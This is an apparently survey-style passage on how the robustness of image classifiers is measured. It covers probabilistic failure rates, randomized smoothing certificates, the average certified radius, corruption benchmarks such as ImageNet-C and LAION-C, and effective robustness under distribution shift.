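Suppose that near an image with n values, the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can reach it with a perturbation of length d by moving straight towards it. A random perturbation of length r mostly moves the image parallel to the boundary, and the part that moves it towards the boundary is typically only about r/√n. As *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, the squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, and in a random direction they all have the same average, which must therefore be 1/n.

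A random perturbation therefore has to be roughly √n times as long as one chosen by an attacker. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. Even at that length, only about one random perturbation in six crosses the boundary, because half point away from it and many others fall short. At ten times the length of the attacker's perturbation, about one in 70 million crosses.

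Real boundaries curve, so the factor will vary, but a classifier can withstand almost all random perturbations of a given length and still fail against a much shorter one chosen to fool it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) therefore defines robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to random noise as separate quantities.

### The probability of failure

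*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) measures robustness around an image by the probability that a randomly drawn perturbation makes the network fail. The tester must choose the distribution, such as one that weights every perturbation within the budget equally. If failure means a changed label, the measure is P(s ≥ 0), where s is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class.

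Webb and colleagues object that once someone has found a single failure, a yes-or-no test doesn't measure how robust a network is. If one perturbation in a billion fools model A on an image and one in three fools model B, both fail the worst-case test. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that noise leaves the predicted class unchanged, while adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below one. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies objects in an autonomous vehicle's path. The network is unlikely to be perfect, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the risk is low enough to deploy it.

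Measuring a very small probability of failure by drawing perturbations and counting failures takes many draws. A tester would need around 100 million draws for one image to estimate a probability of one in a million to within about 10%. Webb and colleagues instead use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

1. Draw many random perturbations and compute s for each.
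2. Keep those closest to changing the label, say the top tenth, and make the lowest s among them the new minimum.
3. Copy the survivors until the sample is back to its original size, then move each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the minimum.
4. Repeat until the minimum reaches zero, where the label changes, and multiply the shares kept in each round.

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the samples, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If no perturbation can change the label, the minimum never reaches zero, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and reports a probability of zero. This result is statistical and doesn't prove that the network is safe. Any failure the program finds does prove that a perturbation can change the label, just as a successful attack would.

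### From one image to a test set

Testers can average these probabilities over all images. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) do this and compare each answer with the correct label, so a network can't score well by always giving the same wrong answer. They found that one random perturbation per image was often enough, because errors in the estimates for individual images cancel out in the average.

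Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an image as a success if the classifier is right for at least a share 1 − ρ of the perturbations to it, where ρ is a set tolerance. They call this probabilistic robustness. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the same term for a network that is robust with at least a stated probability over the inputs it receives, so their tolerance covers a share of the inputs rather than a share of the perturbations to each image.

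An example from Wang, Webb and Rainforth, with some details added, shows that the choice of measure can change which of two networks ranks as more robust. Network A classifies 80% of medical scans correctly under every perturbation, but on the rest it is wrong for half of random perturbations. Network B is right for 95% of random perturbations on every scan, but an attacker can always find one that causes an error.

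| Rule | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under every perturbation | 80% | 0% |
| Right for at least 99% of perturbations | 80% | 0% |
| Right for at least 90% of perturbations | 80% | 100% |
| Average over random perturbations | 90% | 95% |

Wang, Webb and Rainforth would prefer a network like B if the noise comes from imperfect scanners, because B misreads fewer scans. They present their measure as a complement to adversarial risk, not a replacement for it.

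An average can also give extra weight to large losses. Robey and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Rice and others to raise the loss under each perturbation to a power q, average the results and take the q-th root. Increasing q moves the measure gradually from the average towards the worst case. If the loss is 10 for one perturbation in 100 and zero for the others, the measure is 0.1 for q = 1, 1 for q = 2 and close to 10 for very large q. Robey and colleagues object that q, unlike a tolerance of 1%, has no clear practical meaning.

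### A reversal on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against random perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and against PGD attacks. Their training method, PRL, draws random perturbations of each image and reduces the average loss on the worst few.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right for at least 90% of perturbations | Right for at least 99% | Right under PGD |
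|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 83.77% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| PRL | 93.82% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

PRL is the best of the three at both tolerances but the worst under attack. The ordinary network beats DALE at the 90% standard but loses to it at the 99% standard, so the choice of tolerance can also reverse a ranking. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of 13 training methods, reports that adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product, which fits DALE's result at the 99% standard.

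The flat boundary helps to explain why PRL can do so well on random perturbations and so badly under attack. If perturbations are drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around a CIFAR-10 image, 99% of them leave the label unchanged when the boundary is only 0.042ε from the image, and all but one in a million do when it is 0.086ε away. An attacker could reach these boundaries with perturbations about 4% and 9% of the maximum allowed size.

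Robey and colleagues proved a related result for two classes with normally distributed data. As the number of dimensions grows, the accuracy that the best linear classifier loses to meet a tolerance shrinks toward zero for any tolerance above zero, but not for a tolerance of exactly zero. They take this as evidence that worst-case training sacrifices a lot of accuracy to guard against a few rare events. But by the same result, a classifier can meet a tolerance of 1% with little protection against someone who looks for those rare events.

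The right measure depends mainly on where the perturbations come from. Someone who tampers with an image can search for a perturbation that causes an error, so it matters little that random sampling would rarely find one. If the perturbations come from sensor noise, rejecting a network because of one that noise will practically never produce could mean choosing a network that makes more errors in use. Even for noise, the acceptable probability of failure depends on the number of images. If 10,000 cameras each classify 30 images a second and each image has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failure, a failure will occur about once an hour.

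A failure probability also depends on the chosen distribution. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that robustness to one kind of random perturbation carried over well to others they tried, so a tester may not need to know the exact noise in advance. Results for simple noise may or may not carry over to natural corruptions such as fog.

### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated distance of an image can change the prediction. Some certificates use a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. Let m be the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If m has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length r can lower it by at most Lr, so the predicted class stays ahead as long as r is less than m/L. The car photograph had scores of 2.0 for "car" and 1.0 for "truck",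 a margin of 1.0. If L is 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.25 can put "truck" ahead. The certified radius is the smallest value of m/L over all the rival classes.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) applies the same argument to the loss, which a perturbation of size ε can raise by at most Lε. For example, suppose the loss is −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. If the loss starts at 0.1 and L is 2, it stays below log 2 for any perturbation smaller than about 0.3, so p stays above one half and the label can't change.

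Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large networks in general. A simple upper limit is the product of the layers' constants. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, this gives 1,024, but the true constant may be smaller because there may be no perturbation that every layer amplifies fully. If the true constant is 20, the certified radius will be about 50 times smaller than the true constant would give. Developers therefore often design or train networks to have a small constant that is easy to bound.

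### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify large networks without computing their Lipschitz constants. It turns an existing network, the base classifier, into a new one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives the top class with probability at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer is certain not to change within an ℓ2 distance of

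R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof again uses the flat boundary.

1. The base classifier returns the top class on some region of possible images, and the noise around x lands in that region with probability p. The region's shape is unknown, so the proof assumes the worst one.
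2. For an attacker who moves x by a length r in a given direction, the worst region has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. No other region with the same p loses as much probability when the noise moves with the image.
3. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. It has standard deviation σ, so a probability of p puts the boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p).
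4. After the attacker's move the boundary is r closer, and the probability of the top class is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). It stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The base classifier's behaviour under random noise thus gives a guarantee against every perturbation within the radius, including the worst one, but only for the smoothed classifier. The base network's prediction may change under a much smaller perturbation, so a company that certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network to save time has no certificate for its product. Similarly, an attribution map of the base network would explain a different function from the certified one.

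The certificate is also statistical, because testers have to estimate p from a sample. They commonly run the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence, so up to about one certificate in 1,000 may rest on an overestimate of p. Even if all the copies get the same answer, the limit is only about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

Delattre and colleagues also discuss the formula R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.2, it gives a radius of about 0.18, while the simpler formula gives none because p₁ is below one half. The tester must set more cautious limits on each probability, however, because several are estimated at once. According to Delattre and colleagues, two earlier studies got this step wrong, so a published certificate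 may not have its stated confidence.

### The average certified radius

Researchers often reduce these certificates to one figure, the average certified radius (ACR). Images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong count as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using the ACR, mainly because it rewards improvements on easy images far more than on hard ones. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 on an easy image adds 0.70 to its radius. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 on a hard image adds only 0.13, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the image still has no certificate.

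Sun and colleagues also proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the tester takes enough noisy samples. Noise never changes its answer, so the lower limit on p approaches 1 as the sample grows, and the radius grows without limit on every image of the class it always names. The theorem describes an extreme case, because the radius grows very slowly. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, such a classifier would have an ACR of about 0.19 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.56 for a network trained with simple Gaussian noise. To match that network, it would need more than 10²⁹ samples per image.

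With only two equally common classes, the problem appears at realistic sample sizes. Sun and colleagues use σ = 1 to compare the constant classifier, which misclassifies half the images, with one that has p = 0.9 for the correct class on every image. The constant classifier scores higher with 50 samples per image (0.565 to 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756) and higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909).

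To test whether this bias affects real networks, Sun and colleagues designed a training method to exploit it. It starts with Gaussian noise, then discards hard images and concentrates on making easy ones even more secure. The next table compares it with plain Gaussian training and CAT-RS, the best earlier method by ACR, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The last four columns give certified accuracy, the share of images that the smoothed classifier provably gets right within each radius.

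| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method that discards hard images has the highest ACR, although at radius 0 its accuracy is 9.4 points lower than that of plain Gaussian training. It does better at larger radii, where Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. But the average hides the losses on hard images. Of ten papers from leading conferences that claimed the best results with their own models, seven based the claim on ACR alone.

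Sun and colleagues propose reporting the distribution of p, estimated with a large sample such as 100,000. One model is better than another, whatever sample size a later user uses, if it has at least as many images with p above every threshold from 0.5 to 1 and more above some thresholds. For a fixed sample size, they recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best σ for each. Both proposals produce curves, and two models' curves can cross, so the curves don't always show which model is better.

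### Estimates that avoid both attacks and proofs

In 2018, Tsui-Wei Weng and others proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates the minimal adversarial distance without running an attack. It uses the bound m/L, with L estimated locally around each image. To estimate L, CLEVER samples points near the image, computes the size of the margin's gradient at each, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient size in the neighbourhood.

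In the same year, Ian Goodfellow objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving one, and showed that gradient masking can make the result too high. For example, if a network rounds its input, the estimated L is close to zero and m/L is very large. Webb and colleagues, citing Goodfellow, report that CLEVER's estimate is often larger than a perturbation already known to fool the network. CLEVER's developers responded with an extension that uses BPDA to get around steps such as rounding. This addresses masking that the tester knows about, but the score is still an estimate.

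Zhang and colleagues proposed another indirect measure in 2026, based on the Fisher information matrix F(x). For a small perturbation δ, the quantity ½δᵀF(x)δ approximates how far the class probabilities move, so the largest eigenvalue of F(x) measures sensitivity in the worst direction. The measure has two versions. R_norm averages this eigenvalue over the test images, so lower values indicate greater robustness, while R_spec averages the eigenvalue's reciprocal, so higher values do.

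Zhang and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks by these two measures, two kinds of gradient estimate and the success rates of two attacks, PGD and C&W. The table ranks the networks from 1 (most robust) to 4. Their CLEVER measure is a gradient size, so lower is better, whereas higher is better for the original CLEVER score.

| Measure | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ViT-B-16 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
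| Lipschitz estimate | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| "CLEVER" gradient size | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| R_norm | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| R_spec | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C&W attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| PGD attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The six measures rank the networks in three different orders. The two Fisher measures disagree about ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, although they use the same eigenvalues. This can happen because R_norm averages the eigenvalues, so large ones dominate, while R_spec averages their reciprocals, so small ones dominate. Suppose one network has eigenvalues of 1 and 1 on two images, and another has 0.1 and 2.5. The first is better by R_norm, where lower is better (1 against 1.3), and the second is better by R_spec, where higher is better (5.2 against 1). R_spec therefore has the same weakness as ACR, since a few very secure images can decide the result.

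Overconfidence can also distort the Fisher measures. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 stops PGD without making the network harder to fool. It also reduces the eigenvalue to nearly zero on most images, so the network looks extremely robust by R_spec.

Zhang and colleagues also derived an expected order from the networks' designs and describe it as largely consistent with their experiments. However, VGG16 is second from last in that order and first on all six measures in the table. They recommend using the Fisher measures as diagnostic tools alongside attacks. The measures aren't necessarily faster than attacks, since R_norm took about three times as long as PGD for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100.

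### Bracketing the true value

For a given classifier, norm and budget, certificates give a lower bound on the true robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound. If certificates cover 55 of 100 images and attacks fool the classifier on 35, its robust accuracy is between 55% and 65%, with ten images undecided. To prove that another classifier is more robust on these images, a tester would have to certify it on more than 65 of them.

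Published results rarely put close limits on a classifier's robust accuracy, because certified accuracies are far below the scores measured under attack. On CIFAR-10, every perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so a smoothing certificate with a radius of 1.75 covers the whole budget. The highest certified accuracy at that radius in Sun and colleagues' comparison is 23.1%. The leading RobustBench network in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack. The first figure is a lower limit for one classifier and the second is an upper limit for another, so together they don't give a range for either classifier. Part of the gap comes from using an ℓ2 certificate for an ℓ∞ budget, and methods designed for ℓ∞ can prove more. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best certified accuracy in the same comparison is 59.3%, while the C19 network in the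 2026 study of 30 defences had 70.3% accuracy under attack.

Delattre and colleagues attribute part of the gap to overly cautious confidence limits, and part to certificates that ignore how smooth the base classifier is near each image. A smoothing certificate uses only p and assumes the worst possible region, so a real attacker may have to go well beyond the certified radius. The sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. In Sun and colleagues' results for σ = 0.25, certified accuracy with plain Gaussian training is 32.4% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius at this σ is about 0.95, so the zero doesn't show that an attacker could fool the classifier on every image at a distance of 1.0.

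## Does resistance to attack carry over to noise, new photographs and human judgement?

Training a classifier to resist small attacks might also help it in fog or on photographs from a new place, though resistance to attack doesn't guarantee good results in either case. Researchers have tested whether this training helps on corrupted images, new collections of photographs and images designed to show where classifiers and people disagree.

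### Two scores for corrupted images

ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), is a widely used test of robustness to corruption. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want to know how classifiers handle unfamiliar ones.

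To score a classifier on one corruption, the tester adds up its error rates at the five severities and divides by the same total for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (E₁ᴬ + … + E₅ᴬ).

Here Eₛ is the classifier's error rate at severity s, and Eₛᴬ is AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error at each severity, so it compares how much corruption raises the two networks' errors.

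The two scores can rank classifiers differently. In this invented case for one corruption, the corrupted error is an average over the five severities.

| Classifier | Clean error | Corrupted error | Rise | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 43% | 80% | 37 points | 100% | 100% |
| A | 30% | 56% | 26 points | 70% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 52% | 32 points | 65% | 86% |

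Classifier B makes fewer errors on the corrupted images, but corruption adds fewer errors to classifier A. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar reversal between real networks. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7% and a mean relative corruption error of 105.0%, while AlexNet scores 100% on both by definition. They concluded that, up to ResNet, most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better general accuracy. Some later designs improved on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, reached 62.2% and 80.1%.

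Like the prediction-change definition of failure, the relative score favours a constant classifier, whose relative corruption error is zero.

The choice of reference network can also change the ranking, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do. Suppose the reference network's error is 50% under a brightness change and 90% under noise. Classifier X's errors are 30% and 80%, and classifier Y's are 40% and 65%. Y has the lower plain average, 52.5% compared with 55%. But if each error is first divided by the reference network's error, X has the lower average, 74% compared with 76%, because dividing gives more weight to the corruption on which the reference network made fewer errors.

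### Noise and blur, fog and contrast

Adversarial training tends to help with noise and blur, but it often makes a network worse in fog or at low contrast. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports accuracy on 17 corruptions for an ordinary network and for networks trained at six attack budgets. The table shows six of the corruptions and four of the budgets.

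| Corruption | Ordinary | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 28.4% | 85.4% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 72.5% |
| Defocus blur | 67.3% | 86.7% | 85.1% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| JPEG compression | 65.8% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 82.9% | 73.9% |
| Brightness | 83.1% | 91.8% | 89.4% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Fog | 72.4% | 74.4% | 68.0% | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Contrast | 55.3% | 58.6% | 50.4% | 42.0% | 38.2% |

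Averaged over all 17 corruptions, the ordinary network scores 56%, the network trained at budget 2 scores 83% and the one trained at budget 12 scores 68%. These averages could mislead someone choosing a network for a camera on a foggy road, because the budget-12 network is 20 points less accurate than the ordinary one on fog. The budget-12 network also does worse than the budget-2 network on every corruption, probably because training at larger budgets usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The ordinary network may be unusually weak, since it trails the budget-2 network even on brightness, so the size of the gains is less reliable than the contrast between noise and fog.

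*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation for this contrast. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail. Noise varies from pixel to pixel, so it has a relatively large high-frequency part, whereas fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. Adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high-frequency changes and more sensitive to the lowest frequencies. Training on images with added Gaussian noise had the same effect.

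The size of the change may matter too. Halving an image's contrast around mid-grey moves a black pixel by about 64 levels, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Adversarial training within that budget doesn't expose the network to changes this large.

Studies disagree about whether adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions overall. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training could greatly reduce robustness to corruptions, especially fog and contrast, in all the models it tested. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that ℓ2 adversarial training improved accuracy on all the broad types of corruption, although accuracy on fog and contrast still fell. The second study's very small perturbation budgets may explain much of the disagreement, since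 the smallest budget in the table also gave the best average.

Adversarial training may not be the best way to make a classifier robust to image corruptions. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), adding Gaussian noise to the training images gave better overall results than adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark. Adversarial training was better on all the blurs, and both methods did much worse on severe fog and contrast.

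A defence can make a classifier more stable under everyday image changes even if attackers can bypass it, so that stability does not prove resistance to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of slightly changing images, such as a picture sliding sideways one pixel at a time, and counted how often a classifier's label changed from one frame to the next. A defence called adversarial logit pairing reduced these label changes by 41% on a small version of ImageNet, although other researchers had already shown how to bypass it.

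### Accuracy on new photographs

When the photographs come from a new source, a classifier with high accuracy on the original test set usually does well on the new one too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to separate robustness from this general advantage. They plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet networks on the original test images against their accuracy on new ones. After converting each accuracy x to its log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), they found that the points lay close to a straight line for most of the new collections. The line predicts an accuracy β on the new images for any accuracy on the old ones. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and predicted accuracy:

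ρ = acc(new) − β(acc(original)).

For example, suppose the line predicts log-odds that are 0.6 lower on the new photographs than on the original images. A classifier with 75% accuracy on the original images has log-odds of 1.10, so its predicted log-odds on the new photographs are 0.50, which is an accuracy of 62.2%. If it scores 66%, its effective robustness is 3.8 points. For a second classifier with 85% accuracy on the original images, the line predicts 75.7%. If it scores 74%, its effective robustness is −1.7 points, even though it classifies more of the new photographs correctly than the first classifier does.

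A training method can raise effective robustness just by lowering accuracy on the original images, because this lowers the accuracy predicted for the new images. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images when the method is applied to the same network. They consider a method useful only if both figures are positive.

Their study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes transferred little to new photographs. One set of new photographs was ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test set with newly collected images. Among the models that weren't ordinary ImageNet networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive relationship, and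 0 would mean none.

Adversarially trained networks did better on other kinds of shift. Taori and colleagues tested networks on two collections of video frames, counting the worst answer among neighbouring frames that looked alike to people. The effective robustness of adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points on the two collections. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 networks, so the ordinary versions were still right more often. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, an adversarially trained network with an added denoising component had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

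In 2020, training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several collections, and the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the drop in accuracy shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A large amount of data was not enough, since a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### The baseline depends on the training data

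CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions, soon appeared to be an exception. It can classify an image by comparing it with written labels, without training on ImageNet. CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than ImageNet networks. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced this to the kinds of images and captions in the training data, since changing only their number did not affect effective robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) likewise reports that changing the data source can improve effective robustness.

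However, this comparison is flawed because effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as its baseline, and ImageNet is in-distribution only for networks trained on it. Suppose two classifiers trained on different sources each score 80% on images from their own source, 60% on images from the other's source, and 70% on a third collection. If the first classifier's source is the baseline, its accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while the second's rises from 60% to 70%, so the second looks more robust. Using the second classifier's source as the baseline reverses the result.

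*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports this reversal in real models. It compares ImageNet networks with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the baseline, but the ImageNet networks mostly did when the baseline was a YFCC test set. Shi and colleagues therefore use a model's accuracy on both test sets to predict its accuracy on new images, which means fitting a plane instead of a line.

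With both baselines, most of the advantage disappeared. For models trained on a sample of LAION, a very large collection of captioned images from the web, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to about zero. For YFCC models, it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. For larger LAION-trained models that the team had downloaded, it fell from 22.59 to 1.30, though these models kept an advantage of 7.49 points on ImageNet-R.

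Web-trained models can still be right on more of the new images, but their accuracy is roughly what one would expect from their results on both kinds of familiar data. This is hard to interpret because the web contains many drawings and paintings. If a LAION test set contains them too, controlling for accuracy on it may remove part of the ability that ImageNet-R tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports the view that exposure to such images matters. On ImageNet-R and a collection of sketches, a CLIP model trained only on LAION's natural images was much closer in effective robustness to an ImageNet-trained model than a CLIP model trained on renditions was.

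Shi and colleagues' method also requires knowing each model's training data. Companies often keep that data private, so outsiders cannot calculate the score properly for many commercial models.

### LAION-C

Web images create a similar problem for corruption benchmarks. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION contains images resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They argue that ImageNet-C therefore doesn't present new kinds of corruption to a model trained on web images, so a good score may reflect training on similar images.

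The LAION-C benchmark uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web. One distortion rebuilds an image from small tiles of other pictures. The others shift horizontal bands and colour channels, replace the image with bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, paste pieces of other images onto it, or alternately brighten and darken the squares of a grid. Each distortion has five levels of strength. The classifier chooses among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test.

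Li and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. Models perform much worse on LAION-C, and its images are further from LAION's by FID, a measure of how much two collections of images differ in a neural network's internal features (about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C). Neither is conclusive, since a test can be hard because its distortions destroy the object, and FID depends on the network that supplies the features, in this case a CLIP model.

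To check whether the distorted images still contained enough information, the team trained one large model on the distortions themselves.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles (mosaic) | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Shifted bands (glitched) | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Pasted pieces (stickers) | 24.6% | 67.4% |

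The large gains show that most of the images were still classifiable, although Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably used cues that people don't. The gains also show that the benchmark would quickly lose its purpose if developers trained on it.

Nineteen people classified distorted images in a laboratory, making 11,400 judgements. The best models matched the best people on mosaics, shifted bands and vertical lines, and clearly beat them on the other three distortions. The comparison takes the best of 58 models and the best person separately for each distortion, so it doesn't show that any single model beats people on every distortion. People also saw each image for only 2.5 seconds.

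Higher accuracy did not make the models' mistakes more human-like. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Between models and people it ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in a 2021 study of older models. A classifier can therefore equal people on a test of robustness while getting different images wrong.

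LAION-C solves the problem of familiarity but is less realistic, because it uses distortions that cameras don produce, such as turning a street into bent vertical lines. It can test whether a model copes with something new, but a developer who wants to know whether a model will work in fog still needs foggy pictures, whether or not the model has seen fog before.

### Measuring changes in a model's internal description

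Accuracy under corruption depends on the task, but many current models serve several tasks. A vision foundation model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as classifying the image or estimating distances in it. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure how far compressing, blurring or otherwise editing an image moves its embedding. They require a measure to have five properties, with 0 meaning the most robust and 1 the least.

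1. **Bounded range.** The value always lies between 0 and 1.
2. **Monotonicity.** Allowing more versions of the image can't make the model look more robust.
3. **Best case.** The value is 0 if every version has the same embedding as the original.
4. **Worst case.** The value is 1 if the embeddings of some set of versions are spread so evenly that they add up to zero.
5. **Rotation.** Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't affect the value.

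The second property rules out simple averages, because adding many mild edits can lower an average.

Liu and colleagues compared three measures. The models they study scale every embedding to length 1, so each is a point on a sphere. The cosine measure is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the largest angle between any two versions. The Euclidean measure is half the largest distance between any two versions, and always equals the square root of the cosine measure. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the versions.

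Only DivergenceRadius has all five properties, because the cosine and Euclidean measures fail the worst-case requirement. Suppose three versions of an image have embeddings 120 degrees apart on a unit circle. The embeddings add up to zero, so the value should be 1. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, which gives a cosine measure of 0.75 and a Euclidean measure of 0.87. DivergenceRadius is 1, because the smallest ball containing all three points has the same radius as the circle.

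This advantage made little practical difference. Liu and colleagues report that embeddings never spread this far in their tests and that the cosine measure led to the same findings. Whether a version of CLIP or a model of the same size from Meta's DINO v2 family had the larger radius depended on the edit. On ImageNet images, the radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINO v2 and 0.084 for CLIP, while under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

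None of the three measures requires labelled images, which saves the work of labelling. For a given model, accuracy on the edited images fell roughly linearly as the radius increased. There were exceptions, such as CLIP, whose radius was largest under defocus blur even though glass blur reduced its ImageNet accuracy more, by 9.4 points compared with 8.3.

The measures are harder to use for comparing models, because none of the five properties takes the distance between classes into account. A model that gave every image the same embedding would get a perfect score, and a less extreme version of this problem could affect real models. If one model places cats and dogs 0.2 apart and another places them 1.0 apart, a radius of 0.1 is much more serious for the first.

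### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

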